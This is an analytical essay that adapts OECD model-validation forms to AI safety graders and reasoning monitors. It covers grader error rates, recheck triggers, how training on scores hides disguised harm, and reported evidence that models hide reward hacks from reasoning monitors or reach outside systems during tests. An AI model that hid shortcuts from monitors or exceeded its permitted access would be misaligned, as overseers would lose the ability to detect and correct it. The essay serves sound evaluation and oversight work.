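OECD's assessment framework has one form for a model and another for a prediction. The developer fills in the first, the (Q)SAR Model Reporting Format, which covers the information that the 2004 principles require. The person who applies the model to a substance fills in the second, the (Q)SAR Prediction Reporting Format. A regulator then goes through a checklist for each:

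| Subject | Who fills in the form | What the regulator uses |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer | Model Checklist |
| Single prediction | The user | Prediction Checklist |
| Result based on several predictions | The user, with one prediction form for each | Result Checklist |

In 2023 the third row had no form of its own. OECD was considering a separate template because the prediction form has little room to explain how the user combined several predictions. The Result Checklist adds one item, which is whether the user combined the predictions correctly.

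The regulator marks each item as fulfilled, not fulfilled, not documented or not applicable. For a prediction, the regulator can also rate the uncertainty of each item as low, medium or high, and give more weight to the critical items when judging the overall uncertainty. The acceptable level of uncertainty depends on the purpose, so OECD tells regulators to assess a model again when they want to use it for a different one.

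Separate marks for "not fulfilled" and "not documented" are useful. For example, a grader's users should exclude Hindi if the grader failed a test in that language, but if no test was recorded, they could run one.

The forms can't make up for a bad test. Some of the experts behind the framework wanted more guidance on measuring how well a model predicts new chemicals, but the group left it out because scientists don't agree on how to measure this. Regulators also often have to accept gaps in the information. The experiments behind some models are confidential, and each authority decides how much openness it requires. Users of commercial graders also have to decide how much openness to require.

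### A record for a jailbreak grader

A team that validates a safety grader could fill in a similar form. Here is a short one for an invented grader that scores answers to jailbreak prompts:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Endpoint | Compliance: whether most of three trained raters, applying version 3 of the policy, would find that the answer tries to supply what a harmful request asked for |
| Use | Estimating jailbreak success rates before release; not for action against users |
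| Grader | Version 2.1, prompt 7, threshold 0.6, limit of 500 output tokens |
| Reference labels | Three raters for each answer, October 2026 |
| Models validated | Assistant versions 4 and 5 |
| Languages validated | English and French |
| Required reliability | 95% interval for recall entirely above 75%; for the false positive rate, entirely below 10% |
| Tested and excluded | Requests framed as fiction |
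| Never tested | Other languages, answers over 20,000 tokens, tool calls |
| Escalation | A person reads every answer outside the tested conditions, every answer without a verdict and every answer that scores between 0.4 and 0.8 |
| Expiry | A new assistant, grader version, prompt or policy; any training on the grader's scores; otherwise 30 April 2027 |

The error rates go in a table of their own, with the number of labelled answers behind each:

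| Condition | Harmful answers caught | 95% interval | Safe answers flagged | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English, plain requests | 184 of 200 (92%) | 87–95% | 8 of 400 (2%) | 1–4% |
| English, reworded requests | 172 of 200 (86%) | 81–90% | 16 of 400 (4%) | 2–6% |
| French, plain requests | 87 of 100 (87%) | 79–92% | 6 of 200 (3%) | 1–6% |
| English, framed as fiction | 61 of 100 (61%) | 51–70% | 10 of 200 (5%) | 3–9% |

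Fiction is outside the domain because the grader's recall there is clearly below the required 75%. Readers could not have seen this from the pooled recall of 84% alone. The counts also let other users draw their own boundary. Someone who needs the whole interval for recall to be above 85% could use the grader only for plain requests in English.

The team can apply the exclusion because it wrote the prompts and knows which ones use fiction. A monitor's users usually don't know whether a conversation uses fiction, so the record for a monitor should also describe how to recognise each excluded case, or note that there is no reliable way to do so.

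A second, shorter form would accompany each use of the grader. It would record the model under test and how many answers were outside the domain, how many got no verdict and how many were labelled by people. If the team corrected the overall rate with human labels, or combined the grader's verdicts with those of a stronger model, the team should explain how on the form. An AI company could give the regulator's role to people who didn't build the grader and whose work doesn't depend on the grader passing.

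### Official guidance and company reports

*Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) is a set of voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which drew on tests by more than 30 companies. It covers applications built on language models, such as a company's customer-service assistant. An organisation using the kit identifies the relevant risks, sets its own thresholds, tests the application and checks whether the results meet those thresholds. There is no universal pass mark, because a medical application needs more accuracy than one that answers general enquiries.

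Some of this advice describes applicability domains without using the term. IMDA's kit recommends using a public benchmark only if it represents the organisation's context. For undesirable content, it lists one benchmark for Western contexts and separate ones for Singapore and Southeast Asia, which were still in development in January 2026. The kit mostly covers testing before release, but it also has sections on what makes a good evaluator and on testing again after release.

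The thresholds apply to the application's score, so their reliability depends on the grader that produces it. Suppose an organisation allows undesirable content in at most 2% of answers, and its grader misses 40% of such content. If the grader raises no false alarms, an application with a true rate of 3% would score 1.8% and pass. The organisation needs the grader's record to detect that the score is too low.

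IMDA describes the kit as aligned with the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), particularly two parts of the framework's "Measure" function. There, NIST asks organisations to document the limits on generalising beyond the conditions in which they developed an AI system, and to evaluate how well their measurement methods work. A safety grader is both an AI system and a measurement method, so both requests apply to it. The framework is also voluntary, and it doesn't provide a form like OECD's with a field for each condition.

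Developers now publish some information about their evaluators. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on the coverage of its safeguards against misuse and on their robustness to attack, with results divided between cybersecurity and chemical and biological harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix on how the company monitors its own use of its models, including evaluations of the automated monitoring and a list of its limitations. These are long reports that cover a company's models and safeguards as a whole. A one-page record for each evaluator would make it easier to find the conditions under which an error rate was measured, and to notice when the next report uses the same evaluator on a different model.

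### Events that call for a recheck

A fixed expiry date is a useful backstop, but most of the reasons for rechecking an evaluator are events:

| Event | What may have changed | A first check |
|---|---|---|
| A new model to assess | How answers look, and which failures are common | Label some of the new model's answers |
| A new grader version or prompt | The verdicts on the same text | Rerun the stored reference set |
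| A changed policy | The correct labels | Relabel the cases on which the policies could disagree |
| Training on the evaluator's scores | Which failures remain | Label new answers, including unflagged ones |

For a new model, the team can start with a small labeled sample and label more only if the grader does poorly on it. Suppose the grader caught 90% of harmful answers from earlier models. The team finds 50 harmful answers from the new model and investigates further if the grader misses nine or more. If the grader still catches 90%, there is a 6% chance of an unnecessary investigation. If it now catches 70%, the chance of an investigation is 98%. If it catches 80%, the chance is only 69%, so passing the first check doesn't rule out a moderate decline.

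Finding 50 harmful answers may be the hardest part. If 2% of answers are harmful, people would need to read about 2,500 randomly chosen answers. The team could use prompts that produce more harmful answers, though the evaluator's recall on those answers may differ from its recall on answers to ordinary prompts.

A new grader version takes much less work to check, because the labels already exist. The team should compare the verdicts case by case, since two versions can have the same accuracy but make different mistakes. If the new version fixes 20 errors on insults and makes 20 new ones on malware, overall accuracy stays the same but the domain has changed. The team also has to recalculate any confidence threshold or statistical correction derived from the old version's scores. For a commercial grader whose owner can change it without warning, the team could score the same few hundred stored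 cases every week and look for changed verdicts.

A policy change can make some reference labels wrong. The labels remain correct wherever the old and new policies agree, so raters only need to review the cases where the policies differ. The grader then needs to be tested on those cases specifically, because it may keep applying the old policy, as the graders in Alloula's experiments often did.

Between these events, a statistical alarm on the evaluator's scores can give a reason to look sooner.

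A team should also recheck when a better test becomes available. Cheng (2026), in the series of short online posts *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro can control what it writes in its reasoning unusually well, better than any current model. Nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that measures this ability didn't exist yet. Once the benchmark existed, anyone who had validated a monitor on that model's reasoning would have had a good reason to revisit the record, even though neither the model nor the monitor had changed.

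### Training on the evaluator's scores

Training on the scores is the most serious of these events, because it tends to remove the failures that the evaluator can detect and leave the others. An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 500 are openly harmful and 500 are harmful in a disguised way. The grader catches 90% of the open ones and 20% of the disguised ones. The developer trains the model to avoid whatever the grader flags, then collects another 10,000 answers:

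| | Before training | After training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Openly harmful | 500 | 50 |
| Disguised | 500 | 400 |
| All harmful answers | 1,000 | 450 |
| Harmful answers caught | 550 | 125 |
| Recall | 55% | 28% |

The training more than halved the number of harmful answers, but the number that the grader caught fell by 77%, which makes the improvement look larger than it was. The grader's overall recall fell by half because the mixture of the two kinds of answer changed, while the grader and its recall on each kind stayed the same. The model needed no information about the grader for this to happen. The harmful answers that Jev, the commercial grader, confidently passed also came from a model that Lee and colleagues had trained on Jev's scores.

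Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and a monitor can read it. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning during a training run. A shortcut, or reward hack, is a way of getting a high score without doing the task as intended, such as making a program pass its tests without fixing the bug.

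Cheng quotes the details from Google's safety report. The run was small and played no part in any released model. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who looked only at the reasoning might have wrongly concluded that the penalty was working.

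If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, then for every 1,000 hacks at the beginning there were 1,260 at the end:

| | Beginning | End |
|---|---:|---:|
| All hacks | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |

A monitor that caught exactly the hacks mentioned in the reasoning would have reported about 10% fewer hacks while the true number grew by a quarter, so its recall would have fallen from 89% to 64%. A monitor that searched for particular words might have done even worse, because the use of those words fell much more than the number of mentioned hacks.

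In a comparable run at Google, the process that scored the model no longer had access to its reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the decline, although two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in another model. Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

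That rule is sensible for monitors that read reasoning, but it can't protect a grader that scores answers, because developers have to train models on some judgement of their answers. Developers can keep a second evaluator out of training and use it only for testing. This helps less if both evaluators miss the same failures, as safety graders often do. People therefore still need to label some of the trained model's answers, including ones that neither evaluator flagged.

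### Monitors that read reasoning

Even without such a penalty, monitors that read reasoning may be losing part of their domain. The evidence comes mainly from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a system. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

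Reading a model's reasoning works best when the model can't do a task without writing down the steps. To measure how hard a task has to be before a model needs to write them down, AISI gave models mathematics problems and didn't let them write any working. It measured each problem's difficulty by the time a strong competition student would need. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, no model AISI had previously tested could solve problems that would take the student more than about six minutes, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40.

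A task that would take a student 20 minutes was once hard enough that a model had to write something a monitor could read, but GPT-6 Astra can now do such a task without writing. The model may still write out its reasoning in practice, and mathematics problems may be a poor guide to how much a model could plan without writing. But a developer who validated a monitor on earlier models can't assume that the new model's written reasoning will be as complete.

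AISI also asked models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but still had difficulty sustaining it when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网 notes that AISI limits this finding to models given explicit instructions and gives no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use. Cheng's example of Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older model that still leads on this ability, suggests that the trend varies by developer.

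A new design could also let a model do more without writing out its reasoning, so it should trigger a recheck. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) reposted a TechCrunch story reporting that Astra would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model work outside the usual step-by-step sequence. The technique may help explain Astra's result on the mathematics problems, but AISI's test can't separate its effect from that of other improvements in the model.

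For its May 2026 report *Loss of Oversight*, AISI asked experts how today's oversight methods might degrade and what could replace them. They disagreed about whether model designs that reason without text will become standard. Many thought that developers could, with enough effort, train models to be easier to oversee, but most approaches were at an early stage. The experts also disagreed about whether the effects of such training would carry over to real use, which is another question about applicability domains.

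How much a smaller domain matters depends on what else a monitor can see. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. If an agent deletes files it was told to keep, the commands are enough evidence. If it gives a subtly bad recommendation, the reasoning may be the only sign that it did so on purpose. A monitor's record should therefore list separately the kinds of misbehaviour it can detect from actions alone, and state whether the developer put any training pressure on the reasoning.

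AISI still considers monitoring useful, but its *Technical primer* (2026) notes that many of the techniques are new and their limits are not yet well understood. A developer who relies on a monitor should therefore be able to show recent evidence that it works on the current model.

### An outside review of monitoring evidence

Developers decide which transcripts an evaluator reads, and a mistake at that stage can hide failures that the evaluator would have caught. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models got into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, because a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic found three of these by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for transcripts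 in which Claude might have had internet access, but the search missed some. Anthropic found these in August while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and they contained the fourth incident.

The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) to Claude for review. The scan found the four known incidents and no others of similar severity. That is reassuring, but four incidents are too few to measure recall well. A scan that detects only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. A better estimate would come from adding test transcripts with several kinds of known internet access and counting how many the scan catches.

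Monitoring is also part of Anthropic's case that its models are safe to use. In its August 2026 risk report, the company claims, among other things, that expected harm from known misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended) is low, and that severe, unknown misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is very unlikely. It also claims that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that is known or that appears only in certain situations.

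Part of the evidence for the second claim is experience with earlier Anthropic models. Anthropic says this extrapolation from tested models to new ones could fail if relevant capabilities change suddenly as models get larger, or if models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led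 them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Both sides reached the same conclusion for different reasons, and the reasons determine how long the conclusion holds. If the risk is low because monitoring works, it could stay low for a more capable model, as long as monitoring still works on that model. If the risk is low because the models can't do much harm, each more capable model needs a new assessment, and monitoring will matter most once that reason no longer applies. A toxicologist who relies on other evidence to accept a prediction for a chemical outside a model's domain is in a similar position, since that evidence may not apply to the next chemical.

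Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge the company's account of its monitoring but couldn't test the monitors. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR reports that it didn't change any of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

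METR had much better access for a second review, including extensive non-public data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerns the risk from models that speed up AI research. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. It also found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which suggests that limited capabilities may not remain a good reason for confidence for long.
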